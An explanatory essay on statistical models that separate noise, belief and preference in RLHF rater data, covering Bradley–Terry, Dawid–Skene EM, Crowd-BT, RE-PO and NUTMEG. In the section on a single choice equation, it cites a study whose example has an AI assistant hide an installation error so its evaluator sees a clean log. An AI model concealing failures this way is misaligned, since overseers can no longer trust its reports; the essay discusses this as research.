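# Statistical models that separate noise, belief and preference in human preference data

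## What can make two raters choose differently?

Developers train language models partly on *preference data*, which are records of which of two or more replies to a prompt a person judged better. A *rater* is anyone who compares or labels model replies in this way. Raters often choose differently. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake, sometimes they believe different things about the subject of the reply, and sometimes they want different things from the reply. Researchers have built several kinds of statistical model to handle this disagreement, and some help explain its causes much more than others. To judge these models, a reader needs to know how developers use the raters' choices and what a single choice depends on.

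### From picks to scores

The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of how OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, an early assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts produced many pairs. Comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that the model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as separate data points, so the team processed each prompt's comparisons as a block instead.

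Other formats are now in use. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, and thumbs-up buttons. He reports that almost everyone then reduces the comparisons to a chosen and a rejected reply before training. Slight and strong preferences for the same reply therefore leave the same record.

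Developers use these records to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each reply a score. To get from picks to scores they need an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives it in a few steps. Every item has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together. With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times in four. Neural networks put out numbers that can be negative, so one writes each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score r, and the formula becomes

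P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73.1% and a gap of 2 gives 88.1%. Adding 100 to every score changes none of these figures, because only the gap matters. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and says people kept using it because it worked in early RLHF.

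Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' picks. It adjusts the network in many small steps to reduce the average loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen reply 2 points below. The finished reward model then scores the language model's replies in place of the raters, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

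The formula has no term for the rater. Standard pipelines, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes them, pool everyone's judgements and fit one score per reply. If seven raters out of ten choose A, the loss on that pair is lowest when A's score is 0.85 above B's, which gives A a 70% chance of being chosen. The scores don't show who the other three raters were or why they chose B.

### How often raters differ, and over what

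The minority is usually too large to ignore. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, reports about the same rate for pairs of summaries, where random picks would agree 50% of the time. The study's researchers did little better, agreeing with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They reached about 95% only in cases they had discussed together. This increase suggests that some of the disagreement came from mistakes, missing facts or different understandings of the task, because discussion can resolve these but would probably change tastes less. But people also give way to each other in discussion, so the 95% figure doesn't show how much of the original disagreement was taste.

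Two raters can choose differently because of noise, belief or preference. *Noise* is variation that would not recur if the same rater judged the same pair again, such as a misclick or a mistake made while skimming or tired. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue among the influences on raters. It also warns that raters may prefer fluent wrong answers because they sound confident. A rater who knows the subject will reject such an answer, while one who doesn't may well choose it. These raters differ in *belief*, since both want a correct answer. Raters differ in *preference* when, for example, one likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long, and they need not disagree about any fact.

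Raters can also read the task differently. OpenAI told its contractors to infer what the prompt's writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may get this wrong because they didn't write the prompt themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). The prompt can be read as two different requests, and each of the two replies is a sensible answer to one of them. In one reply, the model introduces itself as a server and lists its strengths. In the other, it prints a command prompt and waits for input.

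Zhang and colleagues studied how common such causes are in two datasets where several raters had judged every pair. After setting aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of cases in the two datasets, an underspecified task in 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" and not from raters' mistakes.

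The figures make it hard to treat all disagreement as slips, but they are weaker evidence that it comes from raters' "predilections". The researchers inferred each cause from the text of the replies, without asking the raters. When three of them sorted the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their scheme also has no category for raters who hold different beliefs about the world. In one example, a prompt asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One reply declines and the other offers some, and the researchers classify the disagreement as being about safety refusals. But two raters could easily disagree about a fact here, because one thinks that smacking a dog makes it dangerous and the other thinks it does no harm. The closest category to beliefs is "errors", where the researchers note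 that some raters may miss a mistake or weigh it differently, but this category already combines two separate causes.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) study people who label replies as safe or unsafe. They divide disagreement into operational failures, where a rater misunderstands the task or does it badly; policy ambiguity, where the written rules leave room for interpretation; and value pluralism, where raters hold different views of what is harmful. They separate the three because the remedies differ. Better training and quality control help with failures, clearer wording helps with ambiguity, and pluralism calls for deliberation about whose view should count. They admit that the line between ambiguity and pluralism blurs. For example, a rule that replies should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and anyone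 who makes it precise has to take a side on what brotherhood requires.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) summarises a 1996 psychology analysis by Mumpower and Stewart of why people who see identical evidence still judge it differently. They may be answering different questions, giving different weights to the same cues, or working from different ideas of how the evidence came about. The third explanation is a difference in beliefs about the world, which showing all raters the same two replies does not remove.

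### Stevenson on belief and attitude

The philosopher Charles L. Stevenson distinguished belief from preference in his 1941 essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement". *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963) explains that people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, like doctors who dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other favours less or opposes, so that they cannot both be satisfied. Two men planning dinner who want different restaurants disagree in this way. In both kinds of disagreement, neither person is content to let the matter rest. An argument about attitudes can still be a disagreement in belief, as when two people dispute whether voters will support a tax.

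Stevenson thought that arguments about what is good or right usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. When a union says that wages ought to rise and the company says they ought not to, they differ in attitude because one favors higher pay and the other opposes it. They may also differ in belief, about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company earns. Stevenson wrote that "attitudes are often functions of beliefs". For example, a child stops wanting to touch a live coal once it believes the coal burns. Agreement on the facts may therefore bring agreement on wages, but it may not. Stevenson held it logically possible for two people to share every belief, make no error of reasoning and still want different things because of temperament, upbringing or social position, though he declined to say whether this often happens.

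He also noticed the reverse case. The company may come to favor the higher wage, which ends the argument, even if it still disputes the union's figures on living costs. Similarly, two raters in preference data may pick the same reply but hold different beliefs.

Raters fit his definitions imperfectly, since they seldom meet and don't want to change each other's minds. Philosophers still argue over whether a conflict of desires alone counts as disagreement, a question Bex-Priestley and Shemmer address in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*. For statistical purposes, raters disagree whenever their choices differ. *Informational disagreement* comes from different beliefs about the facts, and *evaluative disagreement* is what would remain if the raters held the same beliefs about the facts. *Persistent disagreement* is any difference between raters that recurs on repeated judgement, whatever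 its cause.

### One equation for a choice

Beliefs have no place of their own in the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add them. They consider an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system has done. An assistant installs some software, hits an error and hides the message. The evaluator sees a clean log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares the two attempts by their expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator. With a subscript j for each rater, the same idea gives an equation that covers every model discussed from here on:

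Pⱼ(A over B) = σ( βⱼ × ( Eⱼ[Uⱼ(A)] − Eⱼ[Uⱼ(B)] ) )

Uⱼ(A), the utility of reply A, is how good A is by rater j's standards once the facts are known. Eⱼ averages that utility over the possible facts, weighting each by how likely rater j thinks it is. The *consistency parameter* βⱼ describes how closely the rater's choices follow these expected utilities. When βⱼ is zero, the rater picks at random, and when it is very large, the rater almost always picks the reply with the higher expected utility.

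Noise therefore enters through σ and βⱼ, beliefs through Eⱼ and preferences through Uⱼ. The model has no separate term for how a rater interprets the task. A mistake about what the user wanted is a false belief about a fact, so it belongs in Eⱼ. But if one rater takes the instructions to mean "judge safety" and another takes them to mean "judge usefulness", they are applying different Uⱼ, even if they share the same personal values. Lambert lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question, so Uⱼ is best understood as the standard the rater applied. The logistic form is also a simplification. Lang and colleagues say that it is false as a description of people, and they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive from it.

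A small example shows the equation at work. A user asks whether to take a certain drug. Reply A recommends it and reply B advises against it. The rater thinks the drug safe with probability p. Reply A is worth 1 if the drug is safe and −L if it is harmful, so L says how bad a harmful recommendation is compared with the good of a sound one. Reply B is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of A is then

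p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L)

For a rater with p = 0.5, L = 3 and β = 1, the expected utility of A is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The gap between the replies is also −1, so this rater chooses the recommendation with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.269.

Two raters who shared all three of those numbers would still disagree about the pair 39% of the time, from noise alone. If β were 3 for both, each would choose A only 4.7% of the time and they would disagree 9% of the time. If the second rater instead had better news about the drug, so that p = 0.9 while L stayed at 3 and β at 1, the gap would be 0.6 and that rater would choose A 64.6% of the time. This disagreement with the original rater is informational. The disagreement is evaluative if the second rater shares the original belief of 0.5 but considers the harm only as bad as the benefit is good, so that L = 1. The gap is then 0, and that rater chooses A half the time.

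### Good fit and identifiability

So far, this section has reasoned from causes to choices. Anyone with preference data has to infer the causes from the choices, which is possible only if the causes are identifiable. A quantity in a model is *identifiable* if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Scores in the Bradley–Terry model are identifiable except for a constant that can be added to all of them. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one gap between two scores, so unlimited comparisons would determine every gap. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the gaps nor which reply is better.

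If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, they can't tell whether the numbers are 3 and 7, 9 and 1, or 12 and −2. *Unidentified*, a set of notes on Bayesian statistics, describes a statistical version of this problem, in which each observation is the total θ₁ + θ₂ plus some random error. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the total, but every pair of numbers with that total still fits the data equally well.

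So a good fit is no evidence that the parts are right. *Sampling Difficulties with Problematic Priors*, from the user's guide for the statistical software Stan, compares a model with two unidentifiable parts to one with a single mean. Both put the total at roughly 0.16, so no check on predictions of the total could distinguish the two models. Software may still report a definite value for each part if the analyst supplies a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any data. The prior then determines how the total is divided between the parts.

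In the drug example, the gap corresponds to the total. If the rater repeated the comparison endlessly, we would learn that they choose A 26.9% of the time and, with β known to be 1, that the gap is −1. But we still couldn't tell whether p is 0.5 and L is 3, because other combinations of belief and value also give 26.9%.

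## How do rater-reliability models decide who is wrong?

The oldest models of rater disagreement assume that every item has one right answer, which lets them ignore differences in raters' beliefs and values. They treat any other answer as an error and estimate how often each rater errs. This is reasonable for many labelling tasks, but it is a strong assumption for preference data because it implies that whenever two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

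### A true label and a table of errors

The standard model comes from medicine. Several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different answers, and no one can look up the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, applied the model to language data. As they described it, every item has a true label, and each label has a prevalence, which is the share of items that truly carry it. Each rater has an error table, which gives, for every true label, the chance that the rater reports each possible label. Unlike a single accuracy figure, this table distinguishes a doctor who misses real cases but never invents one from a doctor who errs equally often in both directions.

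The model also assumes that raters err independently given the truth. If one rater gets an item wrong, the next rater is no more likely to get it wrong too. This lets an analyst multiply the raters' probabilities together. For each candidate label k,

P(k is true, given the answers) ∝ prevalence of k × P(rater 1's answer | k) × P(rater 2's answer | k) × …

where ∝ means that the analyst divides by the total at the end, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

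Suppose three raters label an item A or B, and the two labels are equally common. The first rater is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. The first votes A and the other two vote B. If A is true, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is true, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though most raters chose B. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy, all voting B, to outweigh the first rater.

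Prevalence can also overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two raters out of three choose category 1, but its probability is only 11%, because only a fifth of all items belong to it and the dissenting rater is the most accurate of the three. They also show that a rater who answers "1" nine times in ten, whatever the truth is, has no effect on the result, because that rater's factor is the same for every candidate label and cancels out. A rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the analyst knows that the rater is always wrong.

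### How expectation–maximisation fills in the unknowns

In practice nobody knows the accuracies or the true labels in advance. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates both by alternating between two calculations. It works out the labels from the error tables, as above, and counts each rater's errors against those labels to update the tables.

1. Begin with a guess at the true labels. The majority vote is a common choice.
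2. Count each rater's answers against those labels to get the error tables, and count the labels to get their prevalences. This is the maximisation step, or M-step.
3. Use the tables and prevalences to recalculate the probability of each label for each item. This is the expectation step, or E-step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round the labels are probabilities, so the counts in step 2 become fractions. In the example with three raters, the item now counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others. A rater who often agrees with accurate raters gets a higher accuracy estimate, so their vote counts for more in the next round. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and Toloka includes it in its software for combining crowd workers' labels.

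Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the senses of 45 English words. They collected up to 25 crowd labels for each sentence, at less than half the cost of using trained annotators. The model assigned most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. That is a good result for a task where a dictionary supplies the possible answers, but the certainty is justified only if each sentence has one correct sense and the raters make their mistakes independently.

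### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem odd that anyone can measure errors without an answer key. It works because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. Take two equally common labels and raters who err equally often on both. Write a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect rater. If errors are independent, any two raters j and k satisfy

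2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = aⱼ × aₖ

The three raters above have a = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Someone who saw only these agreement rates could calculate the products a₁a₂ = 0.16, a₁a₃ = 0.16 and a₂a₃ = 0.04. Then a₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8.

An analyst cannot tell from the votes alone whether raters tend to be right or wrong. Raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would produce the same votes as raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 if every true label were reversed. To choose between these solutions, the analyst has to assume that most raters do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" when too many raters always give the wrong answer.

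Rater-reliability models assume that each item has one true label, that raters err independently given that label, and that most raters beat chance. These assumptions make the raters' accuracies identifiable, provided that several raters have judged the same items.

These estimates can be badly wrong when raters' errors are not independent. Suppose the second and third raters always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on every item and still agree with the first rater on 58%. The same algebra then puts the pair's accuracy at 100% and the first rater's at 58%, although the first rater is right 90% of the time. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied the effect of such dependent errors in diagnosing medical conditions that no perfect test can confirm.

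Assuming a single truth also limits what a model can allow to vary between raters. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) models how people grade the relevance of web pages from 1 to 5. It assumes that each rater perceives the true relevance with some random error and converts it to a grade using fixed cut-offs. A strict grader would have higher cut-offs than a lenient one. But Lakshminarayanan and Teh note that estimating cut-offs for each rater makes the true values non-identifiable, so they use the same cut-offs for everyone, which makes a strict grader look inaccurate.

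### From labels to comparisons

Preference data consist of comparisons, and a comparison has no category to get right. The obvious substitute for a true label is a true ranking. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability ηₖ for each rater k. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives every item a score s that all raters share:

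P(rater k picks A over B) = ηₖ × σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − ηₖ) × σ(s(B) − s(A))

With probability ηₖ, rater k reports a choice drawn from the shared scores, and otherwise reports the reverse. When η is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When η is 0.5, the rater picks at random, and that rater's choices don't affect the scores. An η near 0 describes a rater who is malicious or has misread the instructions, and the model corrects for this by treating their choices as reversed.

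The parameter η describes a different kind of noise from the consistency parameter β. If two replies are 5 points apart, a rater with η = 0.8 picks the better one 79.6% of the time, and a wider gap can't raise that above 80%. A rater with β = 0.5 picks it 92.4% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the gap grows. So η suits slips that can happen on any pair, such as misclicks, while β suits raters who struggle mainly with close calls.

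Like the model for labels, Crowd-BT has a mirror-image solution. Replacing every η with 1 − η and reversing every score gives the same probabilities. Chen and colleagues start fitting with η = 1 for everyone, on the grounds that most raters are good, which steers the procedure towards the intended solution. They also report that choosing which rater to ask about which pair achieved 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labelling cost. They measured accuracy against a gold-standard ranking, which makes sense for something like the reading difficulty of texts, but it is less clear what the gold standard would be for whether a joke is funny.

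### Versions for language models

Reliability models have returned because developers worry about bad labels. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern preference datasets are "corrupted or inconsistent". Corruption and inconsistency are quite different. InstructGPT's raters disagreed at a rate within that range, but disagreement alone does not show that anyone's label was corrupt.

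RE-PO adapts EM to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It gives every rater a reliability η, as Crowd-BT does. Let p be the probability, according to the language model in its current state, that the reply the rater chose really is the better one. The E-step calculates the probability w that the rater's label is correct:

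w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

The M-step then trains the language model on the loss

−[ w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p) ]

and sets each rater's η to the average w of that rater's labels. To save computation, Cao and colleagues update η a little after each small batch of data:

new η = (1 − α) × old η + α × (average w in the batch), with α = 0.1

For a rater with η = 0.9, a label to which the language model gives a 20% chance still gets w = 0.69. At 5%, w falls to 0.32. The formulas in Cao and colleagues' paper imply that a label with a very low w still trains the model toward the rater's choice, but more weakly, although they say it flips the direction of training. The label's pull on the gap between the two scores is proportional to w − p, which stays positive as long as η is above one half. At 5%, the pull is 0.27, less than a third of the 0.95 that ordinary DPO would give.

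The team tested the method on two open models, using DPO and three related methods with different loss functions. The scores below come from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and show the percentage of a system's replies that another language model judges better than reference replies, adjusted for length. Label smoothing is a simpler remedy that treats every label as having the same small chance of being wrong.

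| Training method | Mistral-7B: standard | Mistral-7B: smoothing | Mistral-7B: RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | Llama-3-8B: smoothing | Llama-3-8B: RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beats standard training in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, but label smoothing beats RE-PO in two of them. The 7.0-point gain came from a starting reliability of 0.9, while the other three starting values the team tried gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points.

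The datasets behind these results didn't record who had made each choice, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual rater. With a single η, the weight w depends only on how well a label fits what the language model already predicts, so the method gives less weight to labels that the model predicts are unlikely. Some of these labels deserve a low weight. One label, which received w = 0.037, marked as better a reply that gave the right answer, "13", and then continued with a string of unrelated problems.

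A further test used MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, so RE-PO could estimate each one's reliability. RE-PO raised DPO's score from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama-3-8B and from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral-7B. Most raters had estimated reliabilities close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. Changing the starting reliability moved the main peak, but the low tail remained, so the data do contain raters whose choices fit the rest badly. Cao and colleagues call these raters noisy, but some may simply have unusual tastes. The benchmark gains don't settle this, because giving unusual tastes less weight could also raise a score that depends on one judge model's preferences.

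Cao and colleagues also prove that their estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the language model already predicts the noise-free preferences perfectly. To check this, they treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors to copies of the data. The estimates closely tracked the real error rates. But they built the experiment with one truth and random errors, which is what the method assumes.

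Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ordinary users, whom chatbots sometimes ask to choose between two replies. Some users read both, and others click on anything. Cai and Li propose drawing the two replies from different models, a stronger one and a weaker one. If the whole population would prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

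1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

An attentiveness of 0 means choosing at random, and 1 means choosing as the population does. If the population picks the stronger model 80% of the time (μ = 0.8), a user who picks it 65% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the prompts or the replies. Developers would then train only on choices from users whose attentiveness is above some threshold.

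Cai and Li give an example of non-identifiability in their model. Users pick the first model 60% of the time if μ is 0.6 and everyone is fully attentive, or if μ is 1 and everyone has an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li resolve this with outside information, either a limit on plausible values of μ or a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts. But even when μ is known, someone who reads every reply carefully and prefers the weaker model's plain style half the time has the same record as someone who chooses at random, so the filter removes both.

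The chance of an error may also depend on the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater first forms a true preference and that something then flips the label with probability ε:

P(observed choice) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

This is the Crowd-BT formula with an error rate ε for each pair instead of each rater. A logistic regression predicts ε from the length of the replies, the probability the language model assigns to their wording, and the gap between their scores. The label has no influence when ε is 0.5, and above 0.5, training favors the reply that the label marks as worse.

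To test the method, Xu and colleagues removed pairs with close scores from a dataset called UltraFeedback and then flipped up to 40% of the remaining labels. A simulated noise model chose which labels to flip based on features of each pair. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on the resulting labels and measured how often it ranked untouched pairs correctly. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing. The new method's accuracy fell only from 73.1% to 70.8%, while the best competing method scored 54.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B with the same share of labels flipped, the new method scored 78.9% and DPO scored 65.0%.

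These differences are large, but the researchers had introduced the errors themselves. In real data, choosing the shorter reply may not be an error, since the raters Zhang and colleagues studied often disagreed about verbosity. If most raters prefer long replies and some prefer short ones, a model whose flipping rate depends on length can treat the preference for short replies as label errors. On the unaltered dataset, the new method ranked pairs more accurately than DPO, but its replies won no more often (66.9% against 67.0%).

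### Test questions with known answers

All of these methods infer the correct answers from the same choices whose errors they are meant to detect. A developer can avoid this circularity by mixing in test questions with known answers. The share that a rater gets right estimates that rater's accuracy directly, without assuming that raters err independently. In the example of the two raters who sit together, test questions would show that the pair is right only 60% of the time. Test questions also rule out the mirror-image solution. A precise estimate requires many of them, though, since a rater who gets 80 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy about 8 points higher or lower.

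Good test questions are hard to find for preference data. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a comparison typically has no true label, because raters may legitimately want different things. A rater who disagrees with an expert may be careless or may have different tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking each rater's answers against that rater's own earlier answers instead of an expert's.

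A companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), sets out two requirements for questions that avoid the problem. The answer should be certain enough that any careful person would give it, and the question should look like the normal ones, so that raters can't save their effort for the test. The researchers picked such questions with the help of a reward model and tried them on paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, who could earn a bonus. The questions revealed the participants' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which answer to give.

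When a project has no experts to answer its test questions, Chen and colleagues suggest using any pair that more than ten raters have judged and on which at least 90% agree. This works for detecting people who click at random. But it treats the answer nearly everyone prefers as correct, so a careful rater with an uncommon taste will score lower.

### Seven raters against three

Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 pairs of replies. Seven share one ranking of the replies, and the other three share a different ranking that gives the opposite answer on 40 of the pairs. Every rater reports their own ranking without error.

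On these choices, EM starts from the majority vote, which matches the seven raters on every pair, so its first estimate of accuracy is 100% for the seven and 60% for the three. With those accuracies, it assigns probability 1 to the seven's answer on each contested pair, and the procedure stops. Crowd-BT gives nearly the same result, with η close to 1 for the seven and about 0.6 for the three.

The opposite conclusion would be equally self-consistent. If the procedure started by treating the three's answers as the truth, it would rate the three at 100% and the seven at 60%, and it would stop there too. The first solution fits better only because it treats the smaller group as wrong, and so counts 120 choices as errors instead of 280.

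The three might differ because the prompts are questions about medicines, and one reply in each contested pair recommends a drug while the other advises against it.

- They may be careless. All three skim and choose the longer reply, which happens to be the worse one on 40 pairs.
- They may have other values. They share the seven's beliefs about the drugs but think a harmful recommendation is much worse than the seven do.
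- They may know more. They are pharmacists who have read about a side effect that the seven haven't heard of.

The choices are identical in all three cases, so the model estimates the three raters' reliability at 60% each time. A developer would want to handle each case differently, by retraining the careless raters, deciding whose values should count, or trusting the pharmacists over everyone else. RE-PO's formulas treat all three cases the same way. Once the language model assigns a 1% probability to the three raters' answer on a contested pair, a label from one of them has about half a percent of the influence it would have in ordinary DPO, so if they are the pharmacists, training almost ignores the only raters who knew the answer.

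If the three raters do as well as the seven on good test questions, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But these questions can't distinguish unusual values from specialist knowledge, because any careful person answers them correctly, whatever their values or expertise.

The choices also show how often the three raters agree with one another, which the accuracy figure leaves out. If three raters each slipped at random on 40% of pairs, any two of them would agree on only 52% of pairs, and all three would be wrong together on about 6 pairs in 100. The three in the example always agree with one another, and they differ from the other seven on 40 pairs. An analyst could conclude from this pattern that the three are not slipping at random but share something, though it might be a shortcut, a value or a fact.

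Researchers were looking for such patterns soon after Dawid and Skene's paper. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Williams and colleagues, including Skene, asked ten anaesthetists to judge from records whether 200 patients were fit for an operation. They found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other, and separately estimated a single "true" fitness category for each patient. A cluster might consist of doctors who are more cautious than their colleagues, but a model with one true category per patient can only treat their caution as error. More recent models such as NUTMEG let groups of raters have their own true labels, so raters no longer count as inaccurate merely for being in a minority.

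## What does a separate model for each rater or group recover?

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two people rating coffees served at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. For each comparison they picked one rater at random, offered two cups at random temperatures and recorded the choice, but not who made it. They then trained a model on the records under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption that each item has one score. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes.

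This happens because lukewarm coffee wins many comparisons. The rater who likes hot coffee chooses lukewarm over iced, and the rater who likes iced coffee chooses lukewarm over hot. A single person who liked both hot and iced coffee would reject lukewarm every time. Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model. When one simulated rater preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the model trained on their pooled choices often wrote medium-length sentences. The model learned to write both short and long sentences when a single simulated rater liked both but not medium ones.

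The obvious remedy is to record who made each choice and to fit separate models, either for groups of raters or for individuals.

### A true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, start from MACE, a reliability model from 2013. Like Dawid and Skene's model, MACE gives each item a single true label, and it assumes that a rater either reports this label or answers without regard to it. NUTMEG keeps the careless answers but gives every group of raters its own true label for each item. It assumes that the answers arise as follows:

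1. Each item has one true label for each group, and every label is equally likely beforehand.
2. Each time rater j sees an item, the rater pays attention with probability θⱼ.
3. An attentive rater reports the true label of their own group.
4. An inattentive rater answers from a personal habit ξⱼ, such as always clicking the first option.

If the group's true label is t, the chance that rater j answers a is therefore

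P(a | t) = θⱼ × (1 if a = t, otherwise 0) + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(a)

A rater with θ = 0.8 who flips a coin when inattentive reports the group's label 90% of the time.

Ivey and colleagues fit the model with variational Bayes, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating how attentive each rater is, much as EM does. Suppose the other answers give a 70% chance that the group's label is A, and the rater above also answers A. The chance that the rater was attentive and answered A is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that the rater was inattentive and answered A is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The answer therefore counts as 0.56 / 0.66, or 85%, attentive. Adding up these fractions over each rater's answers gives a new estimate of the rater's θ, which changes the label probabilities in the next round. Variational Bayes keeps a range of plausible values for θ instead of the single best value that plain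 EM keeps. It starts from a prior that favors values near 0 and 1, on the view that most raters are either mostly careful or mostly careless.

In the previous section's example, seven of the ten raters share one ranking and the other three share another that reverses 40 pairs. If the analyst gives NUTMEG each rater's group, the model can fit all the answers with two true labels on each contested pair, one for each group. It then estimates that all ten raters are attentive, whereas Dawid and Skene's model estimated that the three were 60% accurate.

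In a larger test, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 raters, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels and five answers each. They varied the share of items on which the two groups held different opinions from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%. As the share of divisive items grew, the five older methods they tried, including majority vote, got the minority's labels wrong more often. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups. Its estimates of the raters' attentiveness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which misclassified many honest minority answers as careless.

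NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had few minority answers to learn from. With five answers per item and a fifth of the raters in the minority, an average item gets one minority answer and about a third of items get none. In a second simulation, where 10% of answers were careless, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the raters. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 answers per item to do as well. It also overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little, so it treated some careless answers as group opinion. These simulations also favor NUTMEG, because the simulated raters behaved exactly as the model assumes and the model was given every rater's group.

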